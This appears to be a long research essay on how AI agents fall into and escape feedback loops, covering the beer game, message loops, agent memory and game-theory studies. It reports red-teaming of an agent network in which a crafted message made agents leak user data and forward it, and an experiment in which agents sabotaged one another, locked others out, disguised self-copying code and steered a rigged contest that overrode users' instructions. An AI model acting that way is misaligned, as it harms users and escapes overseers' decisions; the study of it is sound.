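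Judging each action in advance works well for catching an agent that is about to delete the wrong files. It is less suited to mail loops, because no single reply is dangerous and a judge that considered only the next reply would approve every one. A model that reads the whole record could see that the agent has sent forty thank-yous, if the record is long enough to include them. But it would have to answer "safe" or "unsafe", even though the third thank-you is polite and only the later ones are wasteful.

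R-Judge's records describe one agent, its user and its environment, so a second agent could appear only as part of the environment. To judge whether a loop was dangerous, the model would often need to know the second agent's purpose. Geiger and Halfaker had to find out what each Wikipedia bot was doing before they could tell that most reverts between bots were harmless.

### The beer game

People also understand feedback better in theory than in practice. The best-known evidence comes from the Beer Distribution Game, a classroom exercise from MIT in which four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, every player decides how much beer to order from the next firm up the chain, except the factory's player, who decides how much to brew. Players pay $0.50 a week for each case in stock and $1.00 a week for each case they owe but can't deliver. They aren't supposed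 to talk to one another, and only the retailer sees how much customers buy. Beer takes three or four weeks to arrive, or longer if the supplier has run out.

Sterman (1987, final version 1989), in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, analysed 11 games with 44 players, including doctoral students and senior executives. Customers bought four cases a week until week 5, and eight a week from then on. By the time this change reached the factory, orders there rose to an average peak of 32 cases a week. The players ran out of beer, ordered more and more, and then had far too much. On average, a team's costs were ten times what a well-tuned ordering rule achieved with the same information.

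The main reason was that players ignored beer they had already ordered. Sterman compares this to a hungry diner who orders another dinner every time the waiter passes, until the first one arrives. He found that a simple formula explained about 70 percent of the variation in players' orders:

order = expected sales + α × [(desired stock − stock) + β × (desired beer on order − beer on order)]

Here α is the share of any shortfall that the player tries to make up each week, and β is how fully she accounts for beer already on order, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). Suppose α is 1, and she expects to sell 8 cases a week and wants 12 in stock and 32 on order. She has only 4 in stock but 40 on order, so the 8 missing cases are already on their way. If β is 1, she orders 8 cases, enough to replace what she sells. If β is 0, she orders 16, and she will probably over-order again next week because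 the beer still hasn't come. With 0.34, the average β in Sterman's games, she would order about 13.

The agent in the previous section made the same mistake when it kept starting servers because its report was out of date. Most players also blamed the swings on outside events, when their own orders had caused them. Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, let all players know how customer demand would vary, but orders still swung more widely further up the chain, a pattern called the *bullwhip effect*.

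In *AIM-Bench* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2025), all five language models that played the beer game, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, produced the bullwhip effect by amplifying changes in demand. The effect usually shrank when the agents could see more about their partners' situation. For Qwen-2.5-72B, the two reported ratios between the swings at one stage and the next fell from 13.8 and 23.1 to 4.5 and 10.7. GPT-4o's swings almost disappeared, but Zhao and colleagues think it was just copying its partners.

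Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, ran 32 games of 20 weeks for each of several teams. Weekly demand was a random number from 0 to 8, which has a variance of about 6.7, so a team that passed on each customer order would have had roughly that variance in its orders. The table shows the median for teams of four identical models, alongside two groups of people from an earlier study.

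| Median variance of orders | Each player sees only its own stock | Players see one another's stock |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.7 | 11.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12.3 | 9.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.1 | 20.7 |
| GPT-5 | 13.9 | 11.9 |
| People, first group | 20.5 | 17.6 |
| People, second group | 30.9 | 19.8 |

The reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5, ordered more steadily than the other models and than people, but their orders still varied about twice as much as demand. Jiang and colleagues found that all the models, like Sterman's players, gave too little weight to goods already on order. Replacing a single agent with a reasoning model didn't fix the problem. If that agent was the wholesaler, the distributor or the factory, its own costs fell but the chain as a whole did worse. Jiang and colleagues call this self-interest, but their game rewarded each player for reducing its own costs, while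 Sterman's teams were trying to reduce the total, so the agents may simply have been pursuing the goal they were given.

*Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favourable results, from a comparison of models with more than 100 students. Over 30 games of 25 weeks, GPT-5 mini's average costs were 33 percent lower than the students', and Qwen-3 4B, a small reasoning model, had costs 77 percent lower. Older models had higher costs than the students, but the paper is inconsistent about how much higher, giving about double the students' costs in one place and about ten times in another.

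Costs varied widely around these averages. GPT-5 mini's costs averaged 3,927 but reached 8,644 in its worst game, well above the average for the student teams. Demand was the same in every game, so the differences came from the agents. With Qwen-3 4B, orders varied more between games for agents further up the chain, and later in each game. Long and colleagues then had the model answer 10 or 100 times for each order and used the most common answer, but this didn't make the orders more consistent. They concluded the model had no stable method for deciding how much to order, and made systematic errors such as neglecting goods already on order.

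Qwen-3 4B did best, although with only 4 billion parameters it probably stores much less knowledge about the world than GPT-5 mini. One comparison can't show why it did better, but it suggests that general knowledge isn't what limits performance in this game.

Models can beat people at the beer game and still play it badly. The pilot study *Do LLM-based AI agents missteer accumulation processes like humans?* illustrates this with a simpler task, in which one player adjusts a factory's input once a day for 25 days to reach a target output. ChatGPT agents did better than people, but both did poorly compared with a simple rule that allowed for the delay.

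A competent person is a reasonable standard for the thread between the two email assistants, but too low a standard for loops with long delays, where executives and doctoral students also fail. In the game that Jiang and colleagues used, a fixed formula that subtracted incoming deliveries from each order produced no statistically significant bullwhip effect. An agent that manages stock, servers or staff similarly has to keep track of what it has already set in motion. Current models could very probably explain why, since business schools have taught the beer game for decades and the models' training text must include many descriptions of it, but the models in these studies still neglected the goods on order.

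## Noticing a loop from inside it

An agent can notice a loop only if the text in its context contains some sign of one. Unlike an exam question, that text rarely describes the whole loop. It includes the agent's instructions, the latest message, some earlier messages and anything saved in its memory, but not the messages that other agents send one another in private.

### What one agent sees

Suppose a customer's agent asks a shop when a sofa will arrive. The shop's agent doesn't know, so it asks the warehouse, whose agent asks the haulier. The haulier's agent asks the port, and the port's agent asks the customs broker. The broker's agent has to book an inspection before the delivery, so it asks the customer's agent what date to expect. The customer's agent has no date, so it asks the shop again.

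Each of the six agents has received one ordinary question and passed it to a firm that might know the answer. The first time around the loop, five of them see nothing unusual. The customer's agent has a hint, because it asked for a date and someone is now asking it for the same date. But that question is worded differently and comes from a firm it has never written to.

The more agents there are in a loop, the longer it takes for any of them to get the same question twice. With n agents, the one that received the first message gets the question again with message n + 1, and a third time with message 2n + 1. If an agent suspects a loop only when it gets the question a third time, the earliest the loop could end is message 5 with two agents and message 13 with six. By message 13, each agent has probably done other work, and the earlier question may no longer be in its context.

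Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes a real loop through six agents on an internal platform. The platform had more than 100 agents, each acting for a person and running GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or a version of GPT-5. A timer woke every agent every few minutes, and the agents could post in a forum, send private messages, trade and make payments. The researchers sent one agent a message that led it to disclose private data about its user and forward the message to an agent of its choice. All six agents in the test group did the same. After six hops the message returned to the first agent, and it kept circulating for more than twelve minutes, until the agents reached their action limits. The message caused more than 100 language model calls, which the users paid for.

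Unlike the question about the sofa, this message contained evidence of a loop on the first lap, because it included a request for every recipient to pass it on. People know from chain letters that such a message soon comes back in a small group. By the second lap, each agent had also handled the same request before and could probably still see the earlier copy in its persistent context. A narrow view therefore explains only part of the failure, since the agents had enough information to recognise the loop and none of them stopped it. However, the researchers designed the message to spread, so the test doesn't show how often harmless messages loop.

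In another test on the same platform, one agent collected information from a second agent on an attacker's behalf. It wrote its own longer, friendlier request instead of forwarding the attacker's message, so the second agent had no sign of where the request came from. Microsoft Research points out that only someone who traces messages across the whole network can see this pattern, and that "no single agent has that view."

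Rewording of this kind would also hide a loop. By the time the question about the sofa gets back to the shop, six agents have reworded it, so an agent that looks for identical messages will find none. To notice the loop, the agent would have to compare what the messages mean.

### What memory keeps

To notice repetition, an agent also needs a record of what happened before. The AI Village, a project of the research initiative AI Digest, illustrates what such records leave out. Its agents pursue goals for one to three weeks at a time, with their own computers, email and a group chat. It began with four agents that ran for two hours a day and now has 27 that run for eight. Kozobarich followed them as an outside observer and reports on the experience in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*.

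An agent in the Village starts each session with a prompt that contains its identity, tools and current goal, recent chat messages, its memory file, and a limited history of what it did on its computer. It takes one action at a time, such as a click or a message. After 40 actions, it has to choose which new notes to put in the memory file. Once that file has grown too long, the agent condenses it and works from the shorter version.

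If one in ten of an agent's actions goes into a looping email thread, the agent takes about four turns in the loop before it writes its notes. If it hasn't noticed the repetition by then, it has no reason to record the loop.

Kozobarich describes two ways this kind of compression goes wrong. An agent may forget finished work and repeat it, or it may remember a conclusion but not the doubts about it. False certainty is probably the harder problem for an agent in a loop. An agent that has forgotten its last forty replies could still find them if it looked, but one whose notes describe a matter as settled has no reason to look. Within a session, the Village agents often caught such mistakes by checking their logs, but after several summaries only the conclusion was left.

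Keeping more records didn't solve this. The agents wrote guides and lists of lessons, didn't go back to them, and learned the same lessons again. They can now search the Village's history but have made little practical use of it.

Memory can also be part of a loop. During a campaign against poverty, the agents built an online tool to check who qualifies for benefits and offered it to charities. One charity, Heifer International, sent a polite and probably automatic rejection. The agents treated the reply as proof that their tool was useful, and noted in memory that future emails should mention the reply. The claim grew until they were telling people that Heifer was using the tool to check more than 100 million potential beneficiaries. An agent that read the notes at the start of a session would have found the claim listed as a fact, with nothing to show that it had started as a rejection.

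On another occasion, agents spent a day searching for a document that didn't exist. When people told them so, the agents concluded that the people were trying to make them doubt what had happened. Their logs recorded the search and their discussions of the document, and they took this as evidence that the document was real. As with the wrong delivery date in the shared file, a repetition of the error was taken as confirmation of it.

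Kozobarich describes the Village as a field site and gives no counts, so these incidents can't show how often memory hides a loop.

### Loops in plain view

Limited views and lost memories can't explain every failure. The loops that Shapira and colleagues tried to start involved at most two agents and lasted from a few minutes to about an hour, so the agents could probably see most of the evidence.

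The idea for the experiment came from a false alarm. Some agents seemed to be answering each other endlessly, and their owner panicked and shut one of them down. It later turned out that a user had been prompting them every few messages to write more. The owner, watching from outside, had also misjudged what kept the exchange going.

The researchers then made four deliberate attempts, all through Discord, with instructions from someone who was not the agents' owner. Every attempt involved an agent called Ash, and the last two also involved one called Flux. Both agents ran on Kimi K2.5, so the results don't show how other models would have done.

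The researcher asked Ash to look for recently changed files and to keep checking until nothing had changed. Ash found one changed file, kept checking at increasing intervals for about three minutes, and reported that the files were stable. The request included a stopping condition, so Ash only had to apply it sensibly.

**Two endless programs.** Next, the researcher asked Ash to record the time of its latest check in a file and to monitor the same file for signs that it was out of date. Each check would therefore change the file. Ash avoided getting into a loop itself by starting two background programs with no stopping condition, one to update the file and one to watch it. It then announced that the setup was complete.

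The researcher then asked what would happen if someone requested this for ten files. Ash correctly listed wasted resources, conflicts over files and the difficulty of shutting everything down later. But it left the two existing programs running and didn't ask whether the researcher had wanted permanent monitoring. It offered to build a version that could handle more files.

This is the clearest example in the study of an agent that knew about a danger but didn't notice it in practice. Ash showed the relevant knowledge when asked about ten imaginary files, but had not applied it earlier to two real programs with similar faults. A more charitable reading is that the researcher had asked for monitoring and Ash thought the programs were what the researcher wanted. Even so, a competent human assistant would have mentioned that the programs would never stop.

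In the third attempt, Ash contacted Flux at the researcher's request to compare notes on their recent projects. Flux saw its own Discord messages labelled with its user ID and mistook them for messages from a second copy of itself, so each message it sent could become further evidence that the copy existed. It decided that the two were either the same agent in two sessions or copies made from identical files, and began posting its source code in public to compare itself with the other copy.

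Ash worked out that Flux was reading its own messages as replies from another Flux, but didn't step in. After about six minutes, Flux resolved the confusion by itself and ended the conversation.

Ash had the easier job because, as an observer, it could see that all the messages came from one agent. Flux had to abandon an explanation that seemed to fit what it was reading. Flux's recovery is evidence that an agent can sometimes notice a loop from inside it, even a strange one that its training probably didn't cover.

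The last attempt, a relay, most resembled the two polite email assistants. The researcher told Ash and Flux to respond to each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question, so every answer called for another. The opening question was about how agents coordinate. After about an hour on February 8, 2026, the agents stopped the scheduled jobs that had kept the exchange going. By then they had designed a coordination protocol and turned it into a reusable skill, and Flux had set up a job to check indefinitely for new messages from Ash.

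An earlier text of the paper reported that the relay had gone on for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, and that the owner had to intervene. The one-hour figure comes from the project's web report, which updates automatically whenever someone changes the paper's source, according to the build notes that Shapira and colleagues published. On the project's home page, they also give a duration of about one hour and credit both agents with ending the exchange. The team has checked the paper against its logs and collected proposed corrections on a page called *Suggestions*, which may be how the error came to light. The nine-day figure should no longer be used as evidence.

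The correction matters because a nine-day relay would have been strong evidence that agents can stay in a loop until a person steps in, whereas these two agents stopped without help. But stopping doesn't prove that they noticed the loop, since they may have run out of things to discuss after finishing the protocol.

The protocol also shows why this loop was harder to spot than an exchange of thank-yous. The messages varied and led to a finished product, so comparing them would not have revealed obvious repetition. To see the problem, an agent would have had to ask whether anyone wanted the product.

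### When other agents confirm the mistake

A loop is especially hard to notice when other agents keep adding what looks like new evidence. On Microsoft's platform, the researchers got one agent to post a false accusation against another in the public forum, and nudged a few more agents to support it. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents. The agent that posted it wrote 108 of them, and the other 41 averaged between four and five each. Some agents invented details about what the accused agent had done. The comments and votes made the post more visible, which attracted more of both.

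An agent that joined late saw a popular warning with many apparent witnesses. It could not tell from the thread that an attacker had started the accusation, and it had little evidence of whether any of the witnesses had seen something for themselves. One agent objected, calling the thread "a vibes-based witch hunt", and got more downvotes than upvotes. Low scores on this platform restrict an agent's access to some tools, so an agent that notices a loop and speaks up may lose some of its ability to do anything about it.

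Checking with others may not help either. In another test, Microsoft Research had three accounts it controlled approach an agent with the same false story and vouch for one another. Some agents refused to believe them, and one remarked that "a chorus is not a credential", but many accepted the agreement between the accounts as confirmation.

In the AI Village, a group of agents abandoned a correct observation without any outside attacker. They were playing a game in which some agents secretly became saboteurs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accidentally revealed its role in the group chat. Claude Opus 4.5 noticed at once. Sonnet confidently denied it, even after another agent produced the time-stamped logs. Some agents couldn't find the message, and Opus 4.5 ended up apologising for spreading unverified information.

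Agents can also get information from each other that they lack on their own. Doug and Mira, two of the agents that Shapira and colleagues studied, ran on Claude Opus 4.6. A researcher made the same suspicious request to each separately. Doug recognised the pattern and warned Mira, and the two agreed on a more cautious policy, although nobody had told them to.

A few agents on Microsoft's platform became more cautious too. One began posting frequent warnings about suspicious content, although its instructions contained only a general rule to protect its user's private data. Another wrote a privacy manifesto that became one of the top posts. Other agents later used the manifesto's language when refusing attacks that had worked before, and new agents adopted the same habits before being attacked. Microsoft Research presents this as an early sign of defence but gives no figures for how much it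 helped.

The manifesto spread much as the false accusation did, through a popular post that other agents repeated. A group that quickly adopts good warnings is therefore likely to adopt false ones too, unless its members check what a warning is based on.

### How often agents repeat themselves

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, by Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), is the best-known attempt to count such failures. They collected 1,642 records of multi-agent systems working on coding, mathematics and general tasks. Six experts closely read about 150 of these records, which averaged more than 15,000 lines each, and the team identified 14 types of failure from them. OpenAI's o1 model then labelled the full collection.

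Repeated steps made up 15.7 percent of the failures, and failing to recognise that a task was finished made up another 12.4 percent. Loss of context accounted for only 2.8 percent. This suggests that agents often repeated themselves while the earlier steps were still available to them, although the labels don't establish why the failures happened.

The figures are approximate. When checked against human experts' labels, o1 found 77 percent of the failures they had marked, and about 83 percent of the failures it reported were correct by their standard. Most of the systems ran on GPT-4 or Claude models that newer ones have since replaced.

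The count of repeated steps also differs from the number of loops between agents, because a single agent may repeat its own search and a loop may appear under a different label. In one record, a supervisor agent repeatedly tried to log in to an app. The phone agent didn't tell it the required username format, and the supervisor didn't ask. Cemri and colleagues use this as an example of withheld information, but the supervisor saw a series of failed logins.

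"Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?" classifies both repeating steps and failing to recognize when to stop as system design problems, because a better design can improve results without a better model. In ChatDev, where agents play roles in a software company, one agent could end a discussion before the agent playing the chief executive had agreed. Giving the chief executive the final say raised the task success rate by 9.4 percent.

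Later studies make the figure for repeated steps harder to interpret. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same list to newer models carrying out investigations. Repeated steps were the most common failure for every model, with 86 instances for GPT-OSS-120B and 36 for Gemini 3 Flash. But Gemini 3 Flash had a higher rate of repetition in successful runs (71 percent) than in failed ones (59 percent). An investigator often has good reason to check something twice, so an agent that stopped at the first repetition would lose a lot of useful work. Repetition was an equally poor sign of trouble among the Wikipedia bots.

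*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) objects that the systems Cemri and colleagues studied had a shared coordinator and workspace, and argues that step repetition doesn't arise when each agent has its own context. This may be true of repeated steps within a shared process, but not of repetition in general, since the two email assistants have separate contexts and still repeat themselves. When agents have separate owners, the repetition is spread over several private logs, so nobody has a single record in which to count it.

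Agents also can't rely on an error message to alert them. In *MAESTRO* (2026), a study of how multi-agent systems fail, about 75 percent of failures were silent. The systems produced plausible but unusable answers, and someone had to inspect the answers to find the fault. Shapira and colleagues describe harm that also built up silently. A researcher asked two agents to remember all their conversations with her, then sent more than ten emails with attachments of about 10 megabytes each. After the tenth, the email server stopped working properly. The owner could see storage use rise from one interaction to the next, but the agents never warned him.

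Agents that fail to recognise that a task is finished may not repeat themselves at all. In the AI Village, Claude Opus 4 suggested making a work of art visible from a satellite, and Gemini 2.5 turned the idea into a scavenger hunt for people. Within five minutes, the agents' plans included time capsules buried around the world, environmental sensors and a schedule across 24 time zones, and OpenAI's o3 had begun a flowchart. Each addition followed sensibly from the one before. A hunt needs locations, the locations need records, and people need a way to view the records. The agents also kept praising one another's ideas. This was an escalating loop, but the agents had no number that would show the escalation, whereas the sellers of the fly book could divide each day's price by the previous day's.

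Agents may not stop growth even when it is easy to measure. Kozobarich describes an experiment by the political scientist Andy Hall in which agents wrote a constitution to guide their policy recommendations. It grew from 200 words to nearly 10,000. The agents warned one another about getting bogged down in process, but they kept adding to the constitution.

Telling agents to stop more readily would make them quit too early. Some Village agents finished for the day because another agent said it was wrapping up, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 once quit 80 minutes early after a series of technical failures. The Village eventually introduced automatic reminders for idle agents, but these could also restart a loop that had just ended, as OpenClaw's heartbeats could.

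## Anticipating how other agents will respond

An agent that has noticed a loop still has to decide what to do, and the right choice depends on what the other agents will do next. For example, if one of the two polite email assistants says goodbye, the thread won't end, because the other will reply.

Prediction matters even more when a conflict is escalating. An agent that waits to see how its counterpart reacts has already made the move that provokes the reaction. If each response is 50 percent stronger than the last, the sixth response is more than seven times as strong as the first, so stopping early avoids most of the harm.

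The numbers in this example are invented. Agents A and B work on the same server, and in each round, each agent either leaves the other's work alone or overwrites it. The first table shows how much useful work A gets done in one round.

| Illustration: A's output in one round | B holds back | B overwrites |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3 | 0 |
| A overwrites | 5 | 1 |

Suppose B has just overwritten A's work for the first time. If B now stops, A gets 5 by retaliating and 3 by holding back. If B carries on, A gets 1 by retaliating and 0 by holding back. An agent that looks only one round ahead will therefore always retaliate. Over ten rounds, the result depends on what kind of agent B is.

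| Illustration: A's output over ten rounds | A always holds back | A always overwrites |
|---|---|---|
| B holds back from now on | 30 | 50 |
| B copies A's previous move | 30 | 14 |
| B always overwrites | 0 | 10 |

If B copies A's moves, constant retaliation has earned A more than never retaliating after one round, the same after two, and less from the third round on. A can't tell from the payoffs which kind of B it is facing, so it needs to predict how B will respond. Retaliating once and then holding back would give A 29, almost as much as never retaliating, but only if A doesn't respond when B retaliates in turn.

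### What theory-of-mind tests measure

Psychologists use the term *theory of mind* for the ability to work out what others believe, want and intend, and to use this to explain or predict their behaviour. Tests for language models usually consist of short stories with questions. For example, a story might describe a shopper who puts a carton of milk in her basket when the milk has gone sour but the carton looks normal. One question might be whether she knows that the milk is sour, and another whether she will pay for it or complain to the staff.

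A model can recognise what someone knows or believes and still fail to predict what they will do. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) tested three small open-weight models on both tasks in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*. On a benchmark called SimpleToM, Llama-3.1-8B recognised what a character knew or believed 99.4 percent of the time but predicted the character's behaviour correctly only 28.9 percent of the time. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would have scored about 50 percent. The lower score suggests a systematic mistake. The model may have predicted what someone who knew all the facts in the story would do.

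A reminder about the character's mental state raised the score for predicting behaviour to 63.2 percent. The model could therefore predict behaviour better than it usually did, although Saxena and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove it already had all the knowledge it needed. The models had more trouble with beliefs that change over time. On a benchmark of such questions, with seven or eight options each, they scored between 13 and 36 percent without help and at best about 40 percent with help. This is a concern for loops, where each message may change what the other agent believes. Much stronger models may do better, since the ones tested had only 7 to 20 billion parameters.

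A correct prediction helps an agent only if the agent acts on it. *Position* (2024), a critique of theory-of-mind benchmarks, distinguishes literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do, from functional theory of mind, the ability to choose one's own actions accordingly, and argues that the benchmarks measure only the first. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates the difference with rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who always plays rock, a player with literal but not functional theory of mind would correctly predict rock and then play scissors.

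The same book describes an experiment with GPT-4 in a game where two players want to go to a concert together but prefer different composers. When asked, GPT-4 could explain that the players should take turns choosing, but it didn't take turns when it played. GPT-4 is several generations old, so newer models need to be tested separately.

### Whether models act on their forecasts

In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) tested this with simple repeated games. A model and its opponent each chose between actions A and B, and the prompt contained the payoffs and every earlier move. The opponent chose A with a fixed probability that the model had to infer. The researchers asked the model for its estimate and also trained a probe, a simple statistical tool, to read an estimate from the model's internal activity just before it chose.

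In about 95 percent of games, the model would have earned more by playing the best response to the probe's estimate. The models were no better at acting on the estimates they gave in words. Llama 3.1 70B closed about a third of the gap between random and perfect play, but using the information inside it would have closed almost all of the rest.

One trivial reason was that the models favoured whichever action was labelled A. Writing the probe's estimate into the prompt reduced this bias and strongly affected the choices, but it didn't reliably raise the payoffs. The estimates also reflected new evidence less well as a game went on. By round 10, the agreement between the models' internal updates and correct ones had fallen to less than half its initial value. An agent with this weakness might stick to an early judgement that its counterpart is hostile, even after the counterpart has stopped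 acting that way.

The prompt told the models to answer with only a single letter, which puts models that do better when they can reason in writing first at a disadvantage. The gap between estimates and actions was also smaller in newer models. For GPT-5.4 mini, Sobotka and colleagues found that the gap largely disappeared in games with two actions but returned in games with three.

*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) is more encouraging about the use of forecasts. In most of its games, a model that had correctly identified its opponent's strategy was more likely to choose the best action. This mattered most when the best action was to cooperate, because the model tended to defect when it was unsure. However, the model misidentified tit-for-tat, a strategy that copies the other player's last move, in almost half of the rounds against it. Tit-for-tat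 behaves like the copying B in the illustration, so this is the mistake that keeps a cycle of retaliation going. The models that correctly identified tit-for-tat learned to cooperate with it.

In these games, the opponent had at most two options for its next move. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other side's next action, and then chose a public signal and an action, which didn't have to match. Payne scored actions on a scale where the first use of a nuclear weapon is 450 and all-out nuclear war is 1,000. The models saw descriptions of the actions but not their scores.

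The forecasts were often good. In games without a deadline, Claude's forecasts were off by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. Deadlines led to worse mistakes, because an agent's past behavior is a reasonable basis for a forecast only until its situation changes. GPT-5.2 usually showed restraint when there was no deadline, but became much more aggressive when the game would end on a fixed turn and it was about to lose. In one such game, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's empty threats might be hiding preparations for a real strike, but it still predicted another threat, and GPT-5.2 attacked.

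After correctly identifying a spiral, Claude showed restraint in one game and escalated in another. Against Gemini, it wrote that each side might be mistaking the other's defensive preparations for an attack, and it de-escalated. Against a copy of itself, it described "an extremely dangerous escalatory spiral" and then launched an expanded nuclear campaign, because it thought backing down would invite pressure from other rivals.

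Payne also found that rivals de-escalated after only 25 percent of nuclear-level actions, including threats. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing. The most conciliatory choice any model made was to return to the starting position, which accounted for about 7 percent of all actions.

Escalation may have been the sensible way to win, so these results don't show that the models misunderstood the game. Every game had a winner, and GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models while showing restraint. The simulation also required each model to write a forecast before acting, so the results can't show whether an agent would forecast unprompted.

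### Dilemmas with a single move

In most of these games, one side could gain at the other's expense. In *GT-HarmBench*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied whether models choose what is best for both sides together. They used GPT-5.1 to turn entries from a catalogue of AI risks into 1,535 short scenarios, each with the structure of one of six games. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival country makes the same decision. Each of 15 models played every scenario against itself, and neither side saw the other's choice.

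| Game | The problem | Scenarios | Best joint outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Each side gains by defecting, but both lose if both defect | 490 | 47% |
| Chicken | Each side wants the other to give way, and disaster follows if neither does | 379 | 77% |
| Stag Hunt | A joint project pays most but fails if either side pulls out | 317 | 57% |
| Coordination | The two sides need to pick the same option | 180 | 80% |
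| Battle of the Sexes | Both sides want to agree, but they prefer different options | 141 | 47% |
| No Conflict | The same choice is best for both | 28 | 100% |

Overall, the models missed the best joint outcome in 39 percent of cases. Cobben and colleagues describe these as failures in high-stakes situations, but the figure includes cases that weren't disasters, in which two copies of a model were trying to agree and happened to pick different options.

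The games also differ in how much they reveal about forecasting. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player does better by defecting, whatever the other side does, so cooperation shows a willingness to give up an advantage and doesn't require a forecast. In Stag Hunt, joining the project makes sense only for a player that expects the other side to join. Joint success rates there ranged from 20 percent for Grok 4.1 Fast to 85 percent for Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3 8B. A model with a low rate may still forecast well, because if it expects its copy to pull out and pulls out too, it has predicted correctly.

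Cobben and colleagues added text about messages or contracts between the sides to the scenarios, to test whether these would help. In Chicken, when this text indicated that the other side would give way, a model often did not give way itself. That is the best response to the forecast, but the other side had the same information and responded in the same way. The rate of mutual disaster rose from 6 percent to 26 percent with messages and 38 percent with contracts. The models used a forecast but did not account for the other side making one too. A loop between email assistants can continue for the same reason, if each expects the other to end the thread.

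Stronger models didn't consistently do better. Claude 4.5 Opus reached the best joint outcome 87 percent of the time, more than any other model. But Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, reached it 72 percent of the time, ahead of GPT-5.2 at 63 percent and Gemini 3 Pro at 46 percent. Results also depended on how the games were presented. Adding numerical payoffs to the stories lowered the rate of best joint outcomes in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken by about 11 points on average. When Cobben and colleagues removed the stories and left only the payoffs, the models defected in about 91 percent of Prisoner's Dilemma games. A model's score therefore depends partly on whether it treats a scenario as a shared problem or a contest, which makes the score a weaker measure of how well the model forecasts.

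A larger limitation is that each scenario ends after one choice, so neither side can retaliate, apologise or learn what the other wants. The models also advised a decision-maker rather than acting themselves. Playing each model against itself probably inflates the results too, since scores were 6 points lower on average when different models played each other.

### Three agents and one program

In August 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, which describes an experiment that allowed for all of these responses. Researchers gave three copies of the same model the job of moving a program from Python into another programming language. The program ran on a shared machine, and each copy was told to use a different language. At first, none of them had any information about the others. The researchers did 120 four-hour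 runs for each model. They based the setting on something they had seen in real use.

The three jobs were incompatible but not hostile. An agent whose version had disappeared could have considered several explanations, such as a technical fault, an automatic process that restored the old version, or a colleague with different instructions. Every model Anthropic tested quickly assumed deliberate obstruction. The agents began to sabotage one another's work while protecting their own. They used continuously running scripts to stop one another's programs, and they disabled accounts. They also disguised their own code, some of which could copy itself, as a system tool or another agent's work.

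The agents were wrong at first to assume hostility, but the assumption soon became correct, because an agent that shut down its rivals' programs in self-defence gave them good evidence that someone was attacking them. The experiment started with agents undoing one another's work, as in the disputes between Wikipedia bots, but these agents could also invent stronger ways to do it.

Anthropic sorted the endings into four groups. In a *truce*, all three agents agreed on a solution, often by standing down. In endings by *force*, one agent locked the others out. In endings by *passivity*, all but one of the agents gave up. The remaining runs had not settled when time ran out.

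With Mythos 5, 98 percent of runs (about 118 of 120) ended in a truce. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the oldest models in the study, most runs ended by force or never settled, and dozens were still unresolved after four hours. Most runs with Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 settled within two hours.

In many of the successful runs, the agents wrote notes apologising for what they had done, removed their harmful code, explained the conflict, and asked a person to decide. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote of a hidden background program, "I behaved badly with the cloaked daemon." To do this, the agents had to stop treating the others as attackers and see them as workers with conflicting instructions. That also changes the prediction of how the others will respond, because a worker with different instructions may well accept a truce that an attacker would probably refuse.

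Mythos 5's 98 percent measures only how the runs ended. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent first won by force, then gave the others their access back and agreed to a truce. Returning access ends the lockout, but a truce can't restore deleted data or undo an hour-long outage for customers. The agents could see the risks of using force. A Mythos Preview agent considered cutting off the other two and noted that this might harm real colleagues, but weighed that against a conflict that could make the program unusable.

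Giving up also ended the conflict, and it did less damage than force. But anyone relying on an agent that gave up would still have needed to hear that the work would not get done.

In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to settle the matter by testing which programming language gave the fastest program. In one run, the agent working in Rust proposed a "bake-off" with an objective, measurable criterion. Its private reasoning shows that it expected Rust to win. It looked for measures that would seem neutral enough for the others to accept, and reminded itself not to appear to choose them to favor Rust. The agents working in Go and TypeScript lost, accepted the result, and abandoned their users' instructions.

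This agent accurately predicted what the others would accept and what the test would show, and it worked out how to present the idea. The contest also stopped the sabotage, and a performance test is a sensible way to choose a language. But the choice belonged to the people who had given the conflicting instructions, and asking them would have ended the conflict without a contest that favoured one side.

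The experiment covered only Anthropic's models and one task, and the three agents in each run were copies of one another. Agents from several companies might find it harder to agree on a truce, or might be less likely to all make the same mistake at the start.

### Capability and coordination

More capable models may be better at anticipating others. In the migration experiment, the newer models reached agreement more often and sooner. Newer models also did better in two of Anthropic's other experiments, one on spotting a source that lies and one on combining evidence held by different agents. Sobotka and colleagues found a smaller gap in GPT-5.4 mini, which fits this pattern.

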